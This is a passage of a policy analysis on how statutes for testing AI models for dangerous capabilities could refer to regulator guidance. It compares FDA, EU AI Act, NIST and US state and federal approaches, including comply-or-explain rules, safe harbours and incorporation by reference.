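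The table shows what such delays would mean for an AI test that stays useful for 12 months, assuming that the authority starts work on a replacement when the old test becomes outdated and that the new test is up to date when it appears. If the replacement takes R months, the official text contains an outdated test for R/(R + 12) of the time.

| Route | Period measured | Time | Share of the time with an outdated test |
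|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's report on external evaluators | Workshop to publication | 3 months | 20% |
| Digital Omnibus | Proposal to application | 8 months | 40% |
| FDA drug guidance finalised 2009–14 | Draft to final version | 23 months | 66% |
| FDA guidance by the end of Epstein Becker Green's period | Draft to final version | Over 60 months | Over 83% |
| Major FDA rules, 2000–12 | Early work to final rule | 88 months | 88% |

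The periods aren't strictly comparable, since the figures for FDA guidance exclude the time spent writing the draft, while the figure for rules includes early work. The calculation also makes slow authorities look better than they are, because an agency chooses its test before it publishes the draft. If the draft takes 23 months to finalise, the guidance will contain an outdated test on the day it becomes final, unless the agency changes the test along the way.

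Companies seeking FDA approval nearly always follow drafts without waiting for the final version, so a draft can change how they test within weeks. A writer for Epstein Becker Green thinks this makes things worse. In his view, the only lawful purpose of a draft is to collect comments, and an agency that leaves one on its website for years is putting it into effect without dealing with the objections. His legal argument is debatable, because firms may choose to follow a draft that nobody applies to them. But he is right that slow finalisation leaves firms following a text the agency may know is flawed.

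The FDA has understandable reasons for being slow to finalise guidance. The experts who write it also review applications, many of which have deadlines that the agency promised the industry in return for fees. Other federal agencies increasingly want to see guidance before it is published. In its 2024 report, the FDA agreed that finalising guidance on time is good practice, but it let each centre decide how much staff time to give it. An AI regulator would face the same choice whenever it needed the same few specialists to assess a worrying new model and update an outdated document.

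Targets have helped somewhat. The FDA's device centre aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of the comment period and all of them within five, whether by finalising the draft, withdrawing it, asking for more comments or issuing another draft. Epstein Becker Green found that this centre was among the fastest, averaging about a year and a half. But the target is loose for AI. Comments on the draft about AI-enabled devices closed in April 2025, so the centre could take until April 2028 and still be within three years. When Congress sets a date for a particular document, the FDA often misses it, according to AgencyIQ's *The 176 guidance documents that FDA is currently working on*.

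Final guidance can also go out of date without anyone noticing. In 2015 the device centre began checking its guidance from 2005, 1995 and 1985, and it has since withdrawn more than 200 documents. The biologics centre did not withdraw its advice on the year-2000 computer problem until July 2020. That advice was harmless because nobody needed it any more, but an outdated AI test would do more damage because developers would still have a reason to use it.

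Many firms want more consultation on guidance, which would slow it down further. Commenters on the FDA's plan asked for faster final versions, but also for longer comment periods, fuller explanations and only rare exceptions to the practice of taking comments first. The FDA answers comments on regulations in detail, but it refused to do so for guidance and promised brief descriptions of the main themes and changes instead. It normally allows 60 to 90 days for comments. An authority that revised its AI tests every six months with comment periods of that length would be collecting comments for a third to a half of the year. One commenter suggested that the FDA ask Congress for permission to treat guidance as continually evolving documents. That would suit AI tests better but give firms less say.

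### Late guidelines in Brussels and open drafts at NIST

The European Commission has published some guidelines just in time and others late. It adopted its final guidelines on transparency, including the labelling of deepfakes, on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before most of the duties began to apply. Its guidelines on general-purpose models came out fifteen days before the duties for those models applied. That is enough notice for the officials who enforce the duties, but too little for a company to redesign a testing programme that takes months.

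The guidelines on high-risk AI systems were late. They are meant to help companies work out whether a system, such as software that ranks job applicants, falls under the Act's strictest rules for permitted systems. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. At that point the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August, so companies would have had 75 days to comply after seeing the draft.

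The Omnibus removed that pressure. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products, because harmonised standards and other support measures weren't ready. The EU amended the statute before the Commission had finished its guidance, the opposite of what the argument for flexibility predicts. The missing standards were probably a bigger problem than the unfinished guidance, and the high-risk guidelines concern who is covered, not how to test. Still, the delay shows that leaving details for later can hold up the duty itself if companies can't comply without them.

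NIST's record is mixed as well. CAISI released its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. Ten months later, in early December, there was still no sign of a final version, and CAISI had moved on to new subjects such as uplift.

A long draft stage matters less for an institute without regulatory powers. The international network of institutes built its own document on the draft without waiting for the final version. But a regulator that wanted to use the text would have to rely on a draft or wait for NIST, whose timetable it doesn't control.

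### Wu and Cortez on new industries

Legal scholars were debating speed and informality well before anyone regulated AI models. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defends informal methods in *Agency Threats* (2011). He uses "threats" broadly to include guidance, warning letters, speeches and other ways an agency tells an industry what the agency may do, without making a rule or bringing a case.

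Wu's argument concerns industries whose technology or business methods are changing fast. An agency knows little at that stage. A binding rule may be wrong and hard to undo, but doing nothing may let harmful practices become established. A threat influences firms while the agency learns, and the agency can still make a rule later. Wu doesn't recommend threats for settled industries, where an agency knows enough to use the ordinary procedures.

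Nathan Cortez, also a law professor, replies in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) with the example of the FDA and medical software. In 1987 the agency published a draft policy on which computer products it would regulate as medical devices, and revised it in 1989. Software then spread through medicine, but the FDA never finalised the policy, and in 2005 it withdrew the draft because the technology had outgrown it. Cortez concludes that a provisional statement can become a weak permanent policy. The agency feels less pressure to act once it has taken a position, and companies build their products around that position. He would prefer agencies to make binding rules earlier and handle the uncertainty in other ways, such as letting a rule expire. If they do start with threats, he wants them to do so only briefly.

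The two mainly disagree about whether an agency will return to the subject. Wu's argument depends on the agency doing so, but the FDA left its software draft in place for some 16 years. The agency's other old drafts suggest that this was not an isolated case, but they don't prove that a binding rule would have worked better. A rule from 1987 would have contained the same ideas about software, firms would have had to obey it, and the FDA might have needed years to replace it.

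Cortez's example also differs from AI testing because the software policy was about which products the FDA would oversee at all, so neglecting it left some products with little oversight. If the AI Office recommended a test and then forgot about it, the Article 55 duty to use state-of-the-art methods would still apply. The neglect would do less harm than in Cortez's case, as long as the Office was willing to question a provider that had followed the Office's outdated advice. That would be awkward under *Dansk Rørindustri*, because the Office would need a good reason to depart from guidelines it had not withdrawn.

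### How easily guidance disappears

An authority that can change guidance quickly can also withdraw it quickly. This is sometimes an advantage, as with the FDA's 2008 diabetes guidance, but a government can also withdraw a useful document because its priorities have changed. The rules on how agencies make guidance have been just as unstable.

In October 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13891, which told US agencies to put their guidance in searchable databases and to make regulations on how they issue it. Thirty-two departments and agencies made such regulations, according to *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2021, and told agencies to rescind the regulations.

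The health department had finished its regulation only in December 2020. When the department repealed it, it argued that the procedures were a burden and reduced its flexibility. It even objected to putting a disclaimer on every document. The Competitive Enterprise Institute regards the repeal as political and thinks the department exaggerated the burden. The institute may be right about the disclaimer, which takes very little effort to add. But the FDA's experience supports the department's general point, because drafts, comments and outside review slow guidance down.

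The FDA's own guidance practices survived these reversals because Congress had written their main elements into law in 1997, so no president could remove them by executive order. For the same reason, the institute would like Congress to pass similar legislation for all agencies, though it notes that earlier attempts have failed.

Since 2025, agencies have been under pressure to have less guidance. Executive Order 14192, issued early that year, directs them to identify ten existing policies to repeal for every new one, including guidance. Conti points out that the order doesn't specify whether a draft triggers the requirement or only a final document. Either way, an agency that wanted to publish a new AI test would have to identify ten other documents to repeal. An agency with thousands of old documents could probably find ten, but a young agency might not have that many.

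FDA guidance then fell steeply in 2025, according to Law360's *Blip Or Trend?* (2026). The order may not be the cause, because output also dropped when Trump first took office in 2017. RAPS's *Release of New FDA Guidance Declines Sharply* (2017) counted six documents after he took office and 37 in the three months before. RAPS could not establish whether an earlier order on cutting rules, the lack of a confirmed commissioner or something else was responsible. Outgoing officials had also hurried to publish, which makes the fall look larger. Whatever the reason, the update to a test that becomes outdated just after an election may be delayed.

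Advice on AI testing has gone through a similar reversal. In 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to write guidelines on testing powerful models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) web page lists one result, a second draft on managing the misuse of such models. Comments on the draft were open until 15 March 2025, but Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, during the comment period. NIST kept working on testing, but under different instructions.

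The White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models in August 2026. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House had not released the document, the measures it uses or a starting date. If the text stays secret, outsiders won't be able to tell whether officials have updated it, weakened it or stopped using it.

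A binding rule is harder to abandon than guidance, since an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again to repeal it. At the FDA's median of 7.3 years for major rules, a president with a four-year term could easily run out of time to make or repeal one. A statute is usually even harder to abandon, but the Digital Omnibus shows that legislators can postpone a duty in eight months.

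## How a statute can refer to guidance

Legislators can decide how much a guidance document matters by how they refer to it in the statute. The six versions below all start from the same sentence: "A developer shall test each model for dangerous capabilities before release." In each version, the authority has to prove a violation before it can fine a developer, unless a clause changes this. In the hypothetical case used for all six, the guidance recommends 300 attempts at each dangerous task, and one developer makes only 60, after training its model further to draw out the ability.

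### No mention of guidance

The statute can stop after that sentence, as American drug law nearly does. Since 1938, the FDA has had to refuse a drug if its application lacks "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe, and that provision doesn't mention guidance.

The developer has to run a real test but chooses the method. To fine a developer for making only 60 attempts, the authority would have to prove that those attempts were not a test for dangerous capabilities. With drugs, the burden of proof is on the company, because it needs approval before it can sell. The authority can still publish guidance, but the guidance has only the weak legal force described earlier.

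The duty continues even if the guidance is late, poor or withdrawn. But a developer could ask its model 20 easy questions and claim to have tested it. The authority would probably win a case against that developer. Closer cases would be expensive, and each would settle the status of only one method.

### A deadline for the authority

The second version adds: "The authority shall publish guidance on these tests within six months and review it at least once a year." This gives the authority a new duty but doesn't change the developer's duty or the burden of proof, so the guidance is no more binding than before.

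A 2026 California bill would have a state commission publish standards for auditing AI systems and review them at least annually, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Each standard would show the date of its latest revision. A firm would not be liable solely for failing to follow one.

A statute can set a deadline for guidance, but the agency may miss it, as the Commission did with its high-risk guidelines. An American court can order an agency to take a step that a statute requires, but the case takes time and the judge can't write the guidance. In the EU, a firm probably can't bring such a case, because the treaty doesn't let it sue over a failure to issue a recommendation or opinion.

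Legislators can instead decide in advance what happens if the authority is late. In *Cal. Health & Saf. Code § 18944.21*, for example, the California Legislature told a state commission to consider by July 2023 whether to adopt four safety standards for cooling equipment. If the commission did not adopt all four, then from July 2024 building codes could no longer prohibit certain refrigerants. An AI statute could similarly make a safety institute's latest document the default until the authority publishes its own.

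A statute can also delay the duty until the guidance exists. The Commission first proposed this for the AI Act's high-risk rules, linking their start to the availability of standards. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the legislators instead chose fixed dates that will apply whether or not the standards are ready. A conditional start is easier for firms, but it lets an authority delay the duty by issuing guidance late. For dangerous capabilities, a fixed date seems better because the largest developers already test for them and can continue without official guidance.

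### A duty to consider the guidance

In the third version, the developer "shall consider the authority's current guidance" when it designs its tests. California's legislature passed a clause like this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

The developer making 60 attempts complies if it read the recommendation and had some reason for choosing another number. To prove a violation of this clause, the authority would have to show that the developer ignored the guidance. A short memo would usually defeat that claim, even if a lawyer wrote it after the tests. The developer can also reject poor guidance. If the guidance is late or withdrawn, the developer has nothing to consider but must still test.

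Colorado's 2024 AI law, which concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, used stronger wording than a bare duty to consider guidance. It required a company using a high-risk system to have a risk management policy that was "reasonable considering" the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks, or an equivalent framework. A court could therefore examine whether the policy was reasonable when compared with the framework. Under a bare duty to consider, it could ask only whether the company had read the document. Legislators later postponed the law and debated changing it, so the 2024 text is more useful as a drafting model than as a guide to current Colorado law.

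The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, instead refers to standards without naming any. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten matters, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and assessing whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum number of attempts.

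The framework becomes enforceable because the developer must comply with what it has written. The state can seek a civil penalty if the developer promises 300 attempts and makes 60, but not if it promised only 60. The developer can also drop guidance it has adopted by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way to learn. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their practices, makes them disclose the evidence and keeps the power to check it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The argument weakens as evidence accumulates about which tests work, because SB 53 gives the state no power to make a proven method a minimum requirement.

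Critics raised this point soon after SB 53 passed. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law "lacks updateability" and wants agencies to be able to set formal standards. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 instead has a state department advise the legislature, from 2027, on whether to redefine the law's scope in light of new standards. The legislature would have to make any change itself.

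### Comply or explain

The fourth version is "The developer shall follow the authority's current guidance or publish, before release, its reasons for using another method." The developer making 60 attempts now has to publish its reasons for choosing that number. If it publishes nothing, the authority can prove the violation by showing that the explanation is missing. If it publishes a weak explanation, the authority still has to show that the tests were inadequate, unless the statute requires the developer to justify its method.

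Under EU banking law, when the European Banking Authority issues guidelines, each national supervisor has two months to report whether it will comply and must give reasons if it won't. Companies listed in London have long reported on their governance in a similar way, and the UK's governance regulator has repeatedly criticised them for boilerplate explanations. AI developers could also give boilerplate explanations, but a statute can make that harder by requiring them to answer each recommendation separately and describe the test they used instead.

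Article 55 of the AI Act uses a stricter form of comply or explain. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard has to persuade the Commission that its own means of compliance are adequate, whereas under ordinary comply or explain it only has to give reasons.

Unlike the previous versions, public explanations let the authority see when its guidance is out of date. If 12 of 15 developers explain that they no longer use a recommended benchmark because every model passes it, the authority has good evidence for replacing that benchmark. Some explanations would contain trade secrets or reveal how to draw out a dangerous ability. SB 53 already addresses this problem by letting developers redact material if they describe what they removed and why.

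If the guidance is late or withdrawn, only the basic duty remains. The guidance is non-binding in practice as long as officials accept good explanations for departing from it. If they never do, the developer has the same choice as under a binding rule but must also do more paperwork.

### Safe harbours and presumptions

The fifth version reads, "Following the authority's current guidance satisfies this duty." A developer that makes the recommended 300 attempts only has to prove that it followed the document. The developer that makes 60 hasn't broken the law, but it doesn't get this protection and is in the same position as under the first version.

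Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, has a narrow safe harbour. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile (a supplement to the Risk Management Framework) or another recognised framework. Following NIST guidance alone is not enough. The 2024 text of Colorado's AI law had a similar defence, but the company also had to correct the violation and prove that it qualified.

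Neither state's law required tests for dangerous capabilities. The NIST documents describe how an organisation should manage risk but give few instructions that a court could check one by one, so "substantially complies" could mean a serious testing programme or a well-organised set of written policies. A safe harbour for AI tests would need a much more precise document.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". If a standard covered elicitation but not sample size, following it would not protect a provider that made too few attempts. The presumption is also weaker than a complete defence, because an authority can still try to prove that the provider broke the Act.

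Martin Ebers, a law professor, expected the Code of Practice to bring the same benefit once the Commission had approved it. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), he argued that the Court of Justice would then treat the Code as "part of EU law", as it does harmonised standards, and that the drafting process therefore needed proper procedural rules. He objected that the process was rushed and lacked such rules, even though nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. The wording of Article 55 doesn't support his expectation about the benefit, since it gives the presumption only to those who follow harmonised standards. But he is right more broadly that who writes a document, and how, matters more when the document gives more protection to those who follow it.

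Article 56 originally let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the legislators amended the paragraph containing this power and made the Commission responsible for assessing whether codes are adequate. They probably also deleted the power, which would fit their view that codes have limited legal effect.

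Another provision of the AI Act, Article 57, protects firms that follow guidance given to them individually. It concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for infringing the Act. It remains liable for harm to others, and the authority can still suspend the tests if the system is dangerous.

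SB 53 has an option of this kind for incident reports. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are equivalent or stricter. A developer can choose to meet the state's reporting duty by following the designated document, but it then breaks state law if it fails to meet that document's standards. Non-binding guidance can thus become binding on a developer that opts in.

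The FDA refused to create a safe harbour, but Congress could do so by statute. A court would then probably require notice and comment for a document with this much legal effect, unless Congress had exempted it, so the agency might lose the speed that makes guidance attractive.

If the document is late, developers don't get the promised protection. A poor document is worse, because it protects a developer whose test missed the danger. The statute should provide that developers who relied on a document before the authority withdrew it keep their protection, because otherwise firms will trust the promise less from the start.

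### Incorporation by reference

The sixth version makes the document part of the law: "The developer shall test in accordance with the authority's guidance of 1 March 2027." This is static incorporation, because it fixes one edition of the guidance. If the legislators add "as the authority amends it from time to time", the reference follows later editions, which makes the incorporation dynamic. Under both, a developer that makes 60 attempts when the document prescribes 300 violates the law, and the authority only has to prove how many attempts the developer made.

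The California building provision names fixed editions of its four standards, such as ASHRAE 15-2019. With a static reference like this, everyone can find out what the law is, but legislators have to amend the statute when the document becomes outdated. If the authority withdrew its March 2027 document because the test no longer worked, a statute that named that document would still require developers to run the test.

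A dynamic reference solves that problem but lets the authority change the law without another vote. American courts have sometimes accepted this. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that applies the surrounding state's criminal law, including later changes, to federal enclaves such as military bases. Courts are more suspicious when the later versions come from a private body. When federal agencies incorporate an outside document into a regulation, they must name a particular edition, and later revisions don't apply.

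If a statute dynamically incorporated the authority's own guidance, the guidance would lose most of its non-binding character. The authority would in effect be making binding rules, so it would probably have to put each revision through notice and comment. If it withdrew the document without replacing it, the developer might have no test to run, unless the statute also kept the basic duty.

Under the EU's compromise for harmonised standards, a standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Standardisation bodies can revise the text, but the new version has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it. An AI statute could apply the same rule to documents from a safety institute.

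The wording of the incorporated document also matters. NIST's benchmark guidance leaves the number of runs to the evaluator, so a statute that made it binding would still not require any particular number. Many of the necessary methods don't exist yet, so there is no document describing them to incorporate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework because the proposal's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist". Legislators can still impose a general duty before the methods are ready.

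### The six versions compared

The table assumes that the basic duty to test stays in the statute in every case.

| Clause | What the developer must do | Burden of proof | If guidance is late, poor or withdrawn | Non-binding in substance? | Nearest real law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | Test by a method of its choice | Authority proves the test inadequate | Duty unaffected | Yes | US drug safety provision |
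| Deadline for the authority | The same | The same | Duty unaffected; the statute can name a default | Yes | California's SB 813 (bill) |
| Duty to consider | Also take account of the guidance | Authority proves the developer ignored it | Nothing to consider, or the developer rejects it | Yes | Colorado's 2024 text (stronger); SB 53 (disclosure only) |
| Comply or explain | Follow it or publish reasons | Authority proves that reasons are missing or the test inadequate | Explanations expose poor advice; if there is no guidance, only the basic duty remains | Mostly, if officials accept good reasons | EU banking guidelines; Article 55 (stricter) |
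| Safe harbour | Follow it for protection, or use another method | Developer proves that it followed the guidance | No protection if late; a poor test protects dangerous releases | Formally yes, but the incentive is strong | Texas; EU harmonised standards; EU sandboxes |
| Static incorporation | Follow the named version | Authority proves a departure | A poor or withdrawn version stays binding | No | California building standards |
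| Dynamic incorporation | Follow the latest version | Authority proves a departure | A poor version binds until revised; withdrawal may leave a gap | No | Federal adoption of state criminal law |

### Protecting firms without protecting an outdated test

Legislators who want to keep the guidance optional will mostly have to choose between certainty and freedom for developers. Under a safe harbour, a developer knows which test is enough but has little reason to run a better one. Under a duty to consider the guidance, a developer can choose a better test, but it can also run a careless one and justify it in a well-written memo.

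These invented figures show how the choice depends on time. Suppose developers produce 20 dangerous models a year. The recommended test detects 90% of them in its first year, 60% in its second and 30% in its third. On their own, half the developers would use careful tests that always detect 90%, and half would use weak ones that detect 30%. Assume all developers use the recommended test while it protects them. The table gives the number of dangerous models that go undetected.

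| Clause | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consider | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Safe harbour without an expiry date | 2 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| Safe harbour that lapses after two years, with no replacement | 2 | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Safe harbour with a new test each year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The permanent safe harbour is better in the first year because it improves the careless developers' tests. By the third year it is worse, because the careful developers have given up a better method. This assumes that none of the careful developers would run both tests, though some would. Still, the comparison suggests that protection should end once the recommended test becomes worse than the tests developers would run without that protection.

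To discourage outdated tests, a statute could provide that guidance stops protecting developers after 12 months unless the authority renews it. Developers who value the protection would then press the authority to update the test. But an overworked authority might renew the old test unchanged, so the statute should require it to publish evidence that the test still works on recent models. To keep developers from losing protection halfway through a long study, the statute should apply the version in force when testing began, perhaps for up to six months.

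A statute could also remove a developer's protection once the developer knows that the recommended test has missed a dangerous ability. This would cover the worst case, in which the developer's own engineers find the problem and it releases the model anyway. But the rule would also give developers one more reason not to look for such abilities, since stronger elicitation may reveal one and end their protection.

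Legislators can reduce this incentive by covering what the developer had good reason to know, including published research and warnings from outside testers. They can also reward developers for looking for problems. A developer that finds a problem with the recommended test, reports it promptly and deals with the risk could keep its protection against fines for the earlier test. Judging what a developer should have known removes some of the certainty the safe harbour was meant to provide, but probably not much for developers that follow the research.

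The sandbox rule in Article 57 suggests how to limit the damage further. The statute could protect developers from fines but leave the authority free to demand another test or stop a release, which would protect the public if the recommended test turned out to be bad. A clause combining these replies might read: "The authority shall not fine a developer for using a method that its guidance recommended when testing began, unless the guidance had expired or the developer had good reason to know that the method was inadequate." This would protect the developer making 300 attempts. The developer making 60 would still have to defend its method, so legislators could add a comply-or-explain rule to give it a clear way to do so.

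### The federal bills of late 2026

Three serious bills on the most capable AI models were before the US Congress or in preparation at the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None appears to rely mainly on non-binding guidance.

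The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to the sixth version. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before internal or external use. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, longer than some tests stay useful.

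Binding standards have considerable support outside Congress. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for mandatory government standards because they don't trust AI companies to write their own rules. That is a good argument against letting developers set the pass mark, but a weaker one for making every detail of a test mandatory, since government standards can also become outdated.

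Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would have independent organisations verify the models. Developers would then have a strong practical reason to follow the regulator's guidance even if the statute never mentioned it, as drug companies do with FDA guidance.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The original July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combined several approaches. It would have required developers to describe how they incorporated widely accepted practices, much as SB 53 does. It would also have given a Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks through notice and comment, with a review every year. The 180-day deadline was ambitious compared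 with the FDA's median of 7.3 years for major rules.

The July bill also had an unusual way to keep tests current. Private verification organisations applying for a licence would have proposed their own benchmarks and methods and explained how they would keep up with new technology. The official would have had to revoke the licence of any organisation whose methods had become obsolete. This would have made organisations with a commercial reason to update the tests responsible for doing so, and the threat of losing a licence is stronger than a review date in a guidance document. The official would still have needed enough expertise to recognise an obsolete test, and enough other verifiers to be able to revoke a licence.
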